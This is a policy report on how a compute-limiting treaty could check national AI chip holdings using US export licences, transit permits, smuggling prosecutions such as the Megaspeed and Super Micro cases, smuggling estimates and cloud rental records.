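In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export policy on the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but kept the licence requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export these chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This should lead to more approved licences, each of which will identify a customer and a number of chips.

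The new policy also routes the chips through the United States, which creates more American records than direct shipment would. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the policy covers exports from the United States and appears to be tied to chips on which the 25% import tariff has already been paid. An H200 made in Taiwan would then have an American import entry under the special tariff heading, a licence and an American export filing before it reached China. If it had gone directly from Taiwan to China, the United States would have only the licence.

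Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the conditions as strict. One requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, so another party could confirm what they are. Another limits the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China to half of what American customers have received. Applying that limit requires adding up capacity by country, in the same unit that a treaty might use.

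### The rule of 19 November 2026

For most of this period, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without an American licence. The surge in Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia in early 2025 may therefore have left very few licence files. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap for future sales by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it considers their diversion risk higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting colleagues.

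The licence requirement covers transfers within each country as well as exports and re-exports. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur that sells a server to a data centre in Johor needs an American licence, even though the server crosses no border and the sale does not appear in customs records. A treaty body with access to the licence files could follow a chip one or two owners further than with trade data alone, provided the owners obeyed the rule.

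BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). A separate licence requirement covers chips going to data centres anywhere that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Before that requirement, rented computing usually left no licence record, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing it was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

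BIS has now repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere in the world. BIS never enforced that requirement, so the repeal probably eliminates few records. Without the requirement, a shipment to a Japanese or British company in its home country still leaves no licence file unless a Chinese parent or customer is involved. Licence records are therefore of little use for checking a Japanese declaration.

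#### What the exempt companies' suppliers must report

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country licence, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft can keep filling their own data centres in Singapore or Johor without one. But BIS exempts them only if they meet "certain reporting requirements", so these deliveries should also leave a record.

The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Taiwanese assembler ships servers to Microsoft in Malaysia, the assembler files the report. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says section 743.10 of the export regulations requires these reports monthly. He gives 1 December 2026 as both the first deadline and the start of the first reporting cycle, so the first reports may cover either November's or December's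 deliveries.

Part 743 of the regulations covers the special reports that companies send to BIS. Some of the older ones support the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls. Companies send these twice a year, listing the export-control classification, number of units and destination country. Monthly reports would be much more timely, but a treaty body would need more detail than the older reports contain. One classification covers chips of very different power, so 10,000 chips in the main AI category could equal about 3,000 H100e or more than 20,000, depending on the model. For inspectors to find the chips, the reports would also have to name the site.

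Licences and monthly reports could be used together to put bounds on a country's chip imports. Suppose suppliers report delivering 35,000 H100e to American companies in Malaysia during a year, and BIS licenses another 40,000 H100e for other buyers there. Lawful deliveries must then lie between 35,000 and 75,000. If Malaysia declares imports of 60,000, that fits the range, but so would a true figure of 70,000. The treaty body therefore needs to know how much of the licensed quantity arrived, and BIS would have to collect that figure separately for chips shipped from Taiwan.

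None of this helps with chips that arrived before 19 November. Morrison Foerster adds that some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period. A treaty that started in 2027 would have good American records of new deliveries to these five countries, but poor records of the chips they held at the start.

### Permits in the countries that chips pass through

Malaysia's permits provide a record of chips leaving the country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exports, re-exports, transshipments and transit of high-performance American AI chips, EconoTimes reports, citing the trade ministry. Under the Strategic Trade Act, companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

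The coverage of transit is especially useful because chips in transit may not appear in Malaysian trade statistics. A permit could then link Taiwan's exports to China's imports. It could also help with the exports term in the stock identity, because Malaysia could use it to show that chips it no longer holds left lawfully.

But a permit, like a licence, doesn't prove that a shipment took place, and smugglers don't apply for one. The misdescribed servers that customs officers seized in June 2026 would have looked like ordinary transit cargo in any database of permits. The ministry also said that it was checking whether chips brought in by a company called Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. Searching the permit files should be the easy part of that check. If there is no permit and the chips aren't in Malaysia, the ministry has a case to investigate, but it still has to find the chips.

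The permit doesn't apply to imports that stay in the country, so a treaty couldn't use it as a register of Malaysia's chips. It also covers only American chips, which excludes Huawei's Ascend. "American" needs a definition, because an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan may count as Taiwanese under ordinary customs rules. Malaysia presumably means chips that fall under American export law, but a treaty would do better to define the chips it covers by performance.

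#### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan and Singapore have older permit systems for strategic goods in general. In Taiwan, exporters of listed high-technology goods need a permit and must provide information about the end user and end use. Singapore requires permits for exports and transshipments of listed goods and for some goods in transit. Taiwan's records may be the most valuable, since nearly all advanced AI chips originate there.

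Whether an AI server needs a permit depends on the list. Both systems draw on international lists that have traditionally rated computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations. AI models run mostly on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia gave its B300, a recent AI chip, far less 64-bit speed than the H100. A limit based on 64-bit speed could therefore catch a server full of H100s and miss one full of B300s, which is more powerful for AI. TPP avoids this problem by using whichever type of arithmetic gives the highest score.

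Singapore has generally enforced controls that many states have agreed on, without treating another country's rules as its own law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said in November 2026 that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. It also reports that the ministries are discussing the scope of the new American rule with Washington. A treaty would give Singapore a firmer basis for collecting permits on AI chips, because it would have agreed to the treaty's rules.

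### Who may see the files

An international body couldn't get BIS's database just by asking, because the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to withhold licence applications, licences and related information from the public. The Commerce Secretary can release them after deciding that this is in the national interest. The law also protects information that the United States receives under an international agreement, so it could cover permit files that other states shared in return.

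A separate law keeps export filings confidential, again unless the Secretary finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest. Federal agencies can use the filings for official purposes, and the Census Bureau publishes totals from them. Even the totals can be sensitive, because Nvidia sells so many of the chips that a monthly figure for one country and one model might reveal a single customer's order.

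These rules protect more than company profits. An application may describe a customer's data centre, its suppliers and its plans. A treaty body would employ people from many countries, and American officials would probably worry that such details could reach China. Companies might also disclose less in their applications if they expected a rival to read them.

Customs services already share records under mutual-assistance agreements, and the United States has dozens of these. One service can ask another for documents about a suspected breach of customs law. The recipient generally has to keep the documents confidential and can't use them for another purpose without the consent of the service that supplied them.

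Such an agreement would do little to help test a compute declaration. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 5,000 chips, describes them correctly and pays the tax it owes, but Malaysia leaves them out of its declaration to the treaty body. Malaysia would have broken the treaty without anyone breaking customs law, so a foreign customs service would have no offence to ask about. The treaty body also wouldn't be a party to the agreement.

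### What a treaty would have to add

The Commerce Secretary could open the American files most quickly by declaring that sharing them with the treaty body was in the national interest. This would need no new law, but a later Secretary could reverse it, perhaps during a dispute in which inspectors needed the data. An act of Congress naming the treaty body, the records it could receive and the permitted uses would be harder to undo. Congress would probably want something in return, such as criminal penalties for leaks and equal access to other countries' records.

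The treaty would need to make record-sharing routine. If inspectors had to justify each request, a state under suspicion would learn what they were looking for, and the state holding the records could refuse when the records would embarrass an ally. A monthly transfer of every member's records would avoid both problems.

The treaty would also have to create records where none exist. Members could require a licence for every export of AI chips above an agreed performance level and grant it automatically to any applicant who completed the form. Governments already use automatic licences to monitor trade in some other goods. There would then be licence records for Japan and Britain like those for Malaysia, without the United States having to judge either country a risk. Exporters would have to confirm the model, number of chips and address for each delivery, because a licence shows only that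 a shipment was permitted.

The treaty body might not need full access to the records. It could ask each exporting state for the total capacity shipped to every other state, by model and quarter, and request individual files only where the total did not match a declaration. In most cases, the exporting state would not have to disclose company names. Inspectors would otherwise have to trust the exporting state's addition, so they would need the right to check a random sample of the original files.

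Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China would almost certainly object to its signing the treaty as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under agreements that involve the United States, and a compute treaty could include a similar arrangement for chip exports. Without such an arrangement, the treaty body would have to reconstruct Taiwan's shipments from the importing countries' records, the same records it is trying to check.

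## Audits, seizures and prosecutions

A licence or an invoice can name a false end user, and nobody will know until someone looks for the machines. Auditors, customs officers and criminal investigators have looked repeatedly since 2024, mostly for servers with Nvidia chips. Their cases help show which records failed and how the failures were discovered. But most of the accusations haven't gone to trial, so a treaty body couldn't simply add the alleged chips to its count of a state's stock.

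### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company founded in 2023, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such renting has generally been lawful. The dispute is over whether all the servers stayed in Southeast Asia.

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips, which left about 50,000 missing, or 37% of the known imports. Nvidia's sales ledger couldn't have shown the shortfall, which appeared only when the audit was compared with the import records.

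Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It hasn't said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company "counted every one", but if "substantially all" means 98%, more than 2,700 chips are still missing.

Some of the 86,000 chips may be in doubt too. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If the eight had held equal shares, about 21,500 of the chips would be in question, and the original shortfall would rise to 71,500. The discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, since an operator might rent a hall to another company without knowing whose servers are inside, or Megaspeed might have moved the servers after the visit. Publishing a dated count for each site would help settle this.

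Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US authorities and hired a US law firm to carry out a full inventory, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

The official investigations began before the audit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In June 2025, Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

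In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating whether Megaspeed and several other firms had lied in the paperwork for servers they bought. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had gone further. Evertiq reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Malaysia's check on Speedmatrix's imports, mentioned earlier, is part of the same affair, since Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes Speedmatrix as a Megaspeed subsidiary.

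On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which means that sellers need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the Singaporean and American investigations were still open the next day. No government has yet publicly established that any of the 50,000 chips reached China.

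### Nvidia as auditor of its own customers

Nvidia has some advantages as an auditor. It knows its own hardware, should have the serial numbers, and can refuse future sales to a customer that refuses an audit. But it also has a strong commercial reason not to find anything missing, since a missing server is one that Nvidia or a partner sold to the wrong buyer.

Before the big cases, Nvidia publicly dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claimed there was no evidence of diversion, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. Nvidia had also made Megaspeed one of its official Cloud Partners, along with Aperia, a Singaporean company whose chief executive now faces fraud charges.

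Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to inspect Megaspeed equipment, some of it still in boxes, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, so the government's questions may have prompted the decision as much as the resistance did. Huang couldn't immediately confirm whether Nvidia had told the department about its concerns.

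The no-ship list did not stop deliveries to Megaspeed, which imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At about $34,000 each, the average price of its known imports, that would be roughly 23,000 chips. They may have come from earlier orders or from another supplier; Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia. Either way, a treaty body that assumed Megaspeed's imports ended on the no-ship date would have been wrong, and customs records would have shown the error.

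Nvidia's independence became harder to defend in November 2026, when Huang resigned after admitting to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The board brought him back less than two weeks later, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Few governments would accept an arms-control inspector with such a tie to the company it inspected, though the relationship doesn't show that the audit was wrong.

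Sellers' own checks sometimes work. In a case that American prosecutors brought in March 2026, three people allegedly used false buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million. One company's compliance controls blocked that order and the group's attempt to buy 500 more, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. But an inspection designed for another purpose can miss a diversion. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order, handled by a broker called William, that was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, who wanted to make sure that the equipment was properly installed. The customer was a Chinese appliance company, and Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

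The best arrangement would probably be for Nvidia to supply the serial numbers and for treaty inspectors to do the counting. They wouldn't need to find every chip. If a fraction *f* of the servers on a list is missing, and inspectors pick *n* of them at random, the chance that they find all *n* in place is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 37% of the servers were missing, a random sample of ten would all be present only about 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 2% were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 150. Samples of this size are manageable, but inspectors must choose the servers themselves, give the owner no time to move servers between sites, and be sure that each server is real.

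### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send its products to China without a licence. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company identified only as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.

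Trade records were not much help because of the route the servers took. Workers often assembled them in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan before delivering them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Each delivery could appear in a company's books as an ordinary sale or an internal transfer. The false statement was that Company-1 was the end user.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor. In August 2025 a company audit took place at a warehouse stocked with non-working replicas. The conspirators allegedly prepared replicas again for a Commerce Department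 inspection that December. Prosecutors cite the defendants' encrypted messages and surveillance footage of the preparations.

So a count of boxes and labels could have matched the invoices exactly while the real servers were in China. An inspector could guard against this by having servers switched on to run a test calculation. Checking a whole warehouse of packed equipment this way would be slow, but a small random sample would be enough.

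Electricity capacity is another check, and it doesn't depend on the customer's paperwork. Grunewald cites reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Prosecutors similarly say that Company-1 lacked the capacity to use or even store what it bought. A treaty body with the order book and a list of data centres could have noticed the mismatch before anyone visited a warehouse.

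The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for the rest, alleging only that most of them also went there. Epoch AI's estimate of 141,000 H100e, mentioned earlier, covers the full $2.5 billion, or about 80,000 chips. At the same rate, the $510 million would account for about 29,000 H100e. A treaty body's estimate of China's stock would depend heavily on which of the two H100e figures it added.

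Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or establish how many chips arrived.

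### Searches and tip-offs

In both Malaysian seizures, customs officers found the servers by opening cargo in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. They found the 72 misdescribed servers mentioned earlier on 5 June 2026 and another 30 on 15 October. Neither shipment's declaration indicated that the cargo contained AI chips.

Fortune reports that the airport's customs director linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. Customs called in a Malaysian firm to assist the investigation after each seizure. Customs has said only that the servers were going to "another Asian country" and hasn't disclosed where they came from. The shipments are therefore suspected violations of Malaysia's permit law, and there is no public proof that the servers were bound for China.

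If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, customs stopped 816 chips, or between 800 and 1,900 H100e depending on the model. Even with the more powerful chips, it would take more than seventy such pairs of seizures to match the alleged Super Micro total. A treaty body should leave these servers out of any estimate of China's stock, because they didn't reach China.

Singapore's main case began with a tip-off, without any American request, according to the home affairs minister (Ministry of Home Affairs). In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million in transactions. In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges, including fraud and money laundering, against people linked to Aperia and another company. Four companies also face charges. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

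Fraud is a useful charge for a state that doesn't enforce American export law as its own. Prosecutors have to show that someone lied to a supplier, for example about who would use the servers, but they may not have to show where the servers ended up. A treaty body could therefore still not know which country to count the servers under, even after a conviction. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore brought a similar case in November 2026 against another executive over the purchase of 917 servers, which may contain Nvidia chips.

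A few smaller American cases have produced firmer numbers. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a fake property company had sent 400 A100s to China and that law enforcement had stopped two further shipments. In the case against Hao Global, a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 chips reached China. As of April 2026, this was the only case on Epoch AI's list for which Epoch cited a plea, and it made up less than 1% of the alleged total.

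### Estimating what nobody caught

Known cases can't give a total, because the most successful smugglers don't appear in them. Researchers have tried to estimate the rest by modeling the trade. The first widely cited attempt was *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

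CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, cloud companies buy much larger numbers directly from server makers and re-export some of them. CNAS drew the number of companies and the size of their orders at random, and the median result was 140,000 chips.

The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for cards about 400. Together the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, which seems right because two sellers might advertise the same stock, and some might advertise chips they don't yet have. Still, such an open market would be hard to explain if smuggling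 were rare.

Epoch AI later estimated the total through the end of 2025 in two ways. Its diversion model starts with alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains. Its resale model starts inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer, so the two models should roughly agree:

| Model | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
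|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The resale model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025. Each seller handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20. The model then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, because a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise.

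The combined interval's lower limit of 290,000 is probably too high. It is above the lower limit of either model. Epoch AI calculated the interval by averaging random results from the two models, so a very low result from one was usually averaged with a more ordinary result from the other. That is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but some cases appear in the evidence for both, and the same journalists' reports influence both. If the models tended to err in the same direction, the lower limit would be closer to 200,000.

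The researchers' estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's resale model takes its ranges for seller numbers and volumes from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 builds on the CNAS figure for 2024. If CNAS overestimated the typical seller's volume, all three estimates would be too high.

### What the detection rate does to the total

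The diversion model depends most on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing capacity that journalists or authorities have found out about. Leaving out the random draws, the model is simple:

total diverted = alleged diversion × share that really happened ÷ detection rate

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of that, or almost 90%. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Taking the middle of each range and counting the smaller cases in full leaves about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are typically about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to roughly 150,000.

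Dividing 150,000 by different detection rates gives these totals:

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Varying only the detection rate in this rough calculation reproduces nearly the whole interval of the diversion model. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote, and switching between the two upper limits changes the lowest total by about 60,000 H100e.

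The total depends less on individual cases than on the detection rate, which changes it by a factor of eight. Megaspeed, the largest unresolved dispute, changes it by a factor of less than two. At a detection rate of 25%, removing Megaspeed would reduce the total to about 430,000 H100e, while assuming that all its missing chips went to China would raise it to about 790,000.

An error in the detection rate also changes the estimated total most when the rate is low. The total falls by 750,000 H100e if the true rate is 20% instead of 10%, but by only about 36,000 if it is 70% instead of 60%.

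Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This is plausible, but tax evasion and fraud rates are weak evidence of how easily investigators can find a server that has already left Malaysia.

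The detection rate should rise along with the number of known smuggling cases. Grunewald cites a report in which two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive say she helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, and Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of any offence. If the claim is true, though, known diversion would be far larger than when Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026. Putting the larger number into the formula and leaving the detection rate at 25% might more than double the total, which would probably be a mistake because at least some of those chips were already in the estimate as undetected smuggling.

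A treaty body could measure the detection rate if it had serial numbers. If inspectors obtained the numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips from the Chinese resale market and found 300 of them on a list of chips already known to be missing, the rate would be about 30%. The sample would have to resemble smuggled chips in general, and chips that large companies import for themselves would be hard to include. Even so, a result like this would rule out both ends of Epoch AI's range more easily than any number of further indictments could.

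### How much this would matter to a declaration

For China, ChinaTalk's central estimates give 460,000 H100e from lawful purchases abroad and 904,000 from Chinese chip companies, about 1.36 million in all. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips gives:

| Smuggled chips, H100e | China's implied stock, H100e |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.65 million |
| 660,000 | 2.02 million |
| 1.6 million | 2.96 million |

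If China declared 1.36 million H100e, it would be denying that it had any smuggled chips, and a treaty body could challenge that with some confidence. But the same evidence couldn't disprove a declaration of 1.7 million, even though the true stock might be more than a million higher. China could therefore pass the check by admitting to a modest amount of smuggling. Uncertainty in the lawful and domestic figures would make an understated declaration even harder to disprove.

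Whether the uncertainty about smuggling matters depends on the treaty's terms. If the top tier started at 1 million H100e, China would be in it on any of these figures. But if the treaty froze each state's capacity at its declared level, or set a boundary at 2 million, China's obligations would depend on how much compute had been smuggled in.

A transit state has the opposite problem, because records of its imports include chips that have left. Epoch AI converts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips into about 111,000 H100e, assuming most were B200s. That is about 5% of the central estimate for China, but it could be most of a smaller state's total. Suppose records show that a state imported 150,000 H100e, but smugglers have taken 111,000 of them out. If the state declares the 39,000 it still has, it will appear to be hiding nearly three-quarters of its chips. If it declares 150,000 to match the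 records, it will exceed the 100,000 boundary in the earlier example and take on obligations for chips it doesn't have.

The treaty body would see the same gap if the chips were in an undeclared warehouse. It could ask the state to search, but a failure to find them would be consistent with either explanation. It also could not safely move the 111,000 to China's account, since Nvidia says it has located substantially all of them. Until someone found the chips, the least bad solution might be to record them in a separate account that counted towards neither state's tier, and to require the transit state to open its customs files and data centres to inspectors. The exemption would need a time limit, because a state might try to use it to hide chips.

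## Cloud and data-centre records

A customs entry describes a server on the day it crosses the border, while the company that runs the server keeps records for years afterwards of which rack it is in, whether it works, who rents it and for how many hours. These are the only routine records that connect a chip to its user, but operators publish almost none of them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, notes that if cloud providers track how much computing they rent to Chinese companies, they don't share the figure publicly or, as far as its author knows, with the US government.

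### What an operator knows

Several companies can have a part in one data centre, and each knows different things:

| Company | Chips installed | Customer | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building operator that hosts other companies' servers | Number of racks, perhaps not the chip models | The owner of the servers | Only what the electricity meter shows |
| Cloud provider that owns the servers | Model and serial number | Whoever signed the contract | In its logs and bills |
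| Reseller of cloud capacity | Only what it has rented | The final customer, or another reseller | In its logs and bills |

Data-centre operators that only host their tenants' servers may have assumed that US export controls weren't a serious concern for them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). Many have probably never asked who rents the chips in their buildings.

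Resale makes double counting easy. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, for example, gets some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. If both companies reported the same hours, a treaty body would count them twice, and only the last contract in the chain would name the user.

Even that contract may not name the user's parent company, because a provider can bill a user without knowing who owns it. American rules have begun to make operators ask about their customers. When a seller applies to export H200s to China under the January 2026 policy, it must describe how the buyer checks its customers. It must also list any intended remote users in China, Cuba and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But that list is based on the user's location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary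 in Singapore might not appear on it.

To compare rentals with a declaration, a treaty body would have to convert hours into capacity:

average capacity used = chips rented × H100e per chip × hours rented ÷ hours in the period

A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for three months uses an average of 2,500 H100e over the year, but could have trained a model on all 10,000 during those months. If the treaty is meant to limit large training runs, it is probably better to count the peak than the average.

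Electricity bills offer a rough check on the inventory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone. A 50-megawatt site could therefore power about 36,000 H100s. It could power only about 25,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but these would equal about 57,000 H100e. Inspectors could use the bills to catch a site that declared 5,000 H100e while drawing 50 megawatts, but not to determine whether it had 40,000 or 50,000.

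Nanos and colleagues claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. By the same conversion, that much power would run about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B200s to equal 1.7 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own power, both numbers double. Even 1.1 million is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, though that estimate stops at the end of 2025.

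### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI divides its estimates of each maker's chip sales among the buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' reports, capital spending and its own data on large data centres. Like the sales estimates, the results have 90% ranges, but these also allow for errors in each buyer's share. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 million for all Chinese companies combined.

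Many of the errors affect all companies' estimates in the same direction. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, the figures for all of Nvidia's customers are too high. It may therefore be clear that one company owns more Nvidia chips than another even when their ranges overlap. Shares should be more reliable than totals for the same reason, but a tier boundary in H100e depends on the totals.

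The ownership figures are also of little use for checking smaller states. Everyone other than the five American companies and the Chinese companies owns less than 25% of the world's capacity, or under 5 million H100e. That remainder includes large American firms such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world total in a category called "Other", which could include an unnamed Malaysian company with 100,000 H100e.

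The figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's. Meta owns many chips and also rents from Google and CoreWeave. The American companies' share is close to the 72% of computing power that Epoch AI places in the United States, but this is partly a coincidence, because some of their chips are abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

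The two estimates differ more for China, at just over 5% by ownership and about 10% by location. Smuggled chips could explain most of the difference, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership figure for China. Adding 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips to the ownership figure of about 1 million gives 1.7 million, or roughly 8% of a world total of 20 million. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

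### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Grunewald explains that until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent advanced Nvidia chips abroad lawfully if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

ChinaTalk has published an estimate that allows a rough check. It puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and includes chips that Chinese companies can use abroad. Subtracting its figures for the other sources leaves the rented part:

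| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Rented abroad (the remainder) | about 980,000 |

Smuggled and rented chips then come to about 1.4 million H100e, or 51% of the total, which is close to Grunewald's "almost half". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grunewald helped produce the CNAS estimate on which ChinaTalk's smuggling figure builds.

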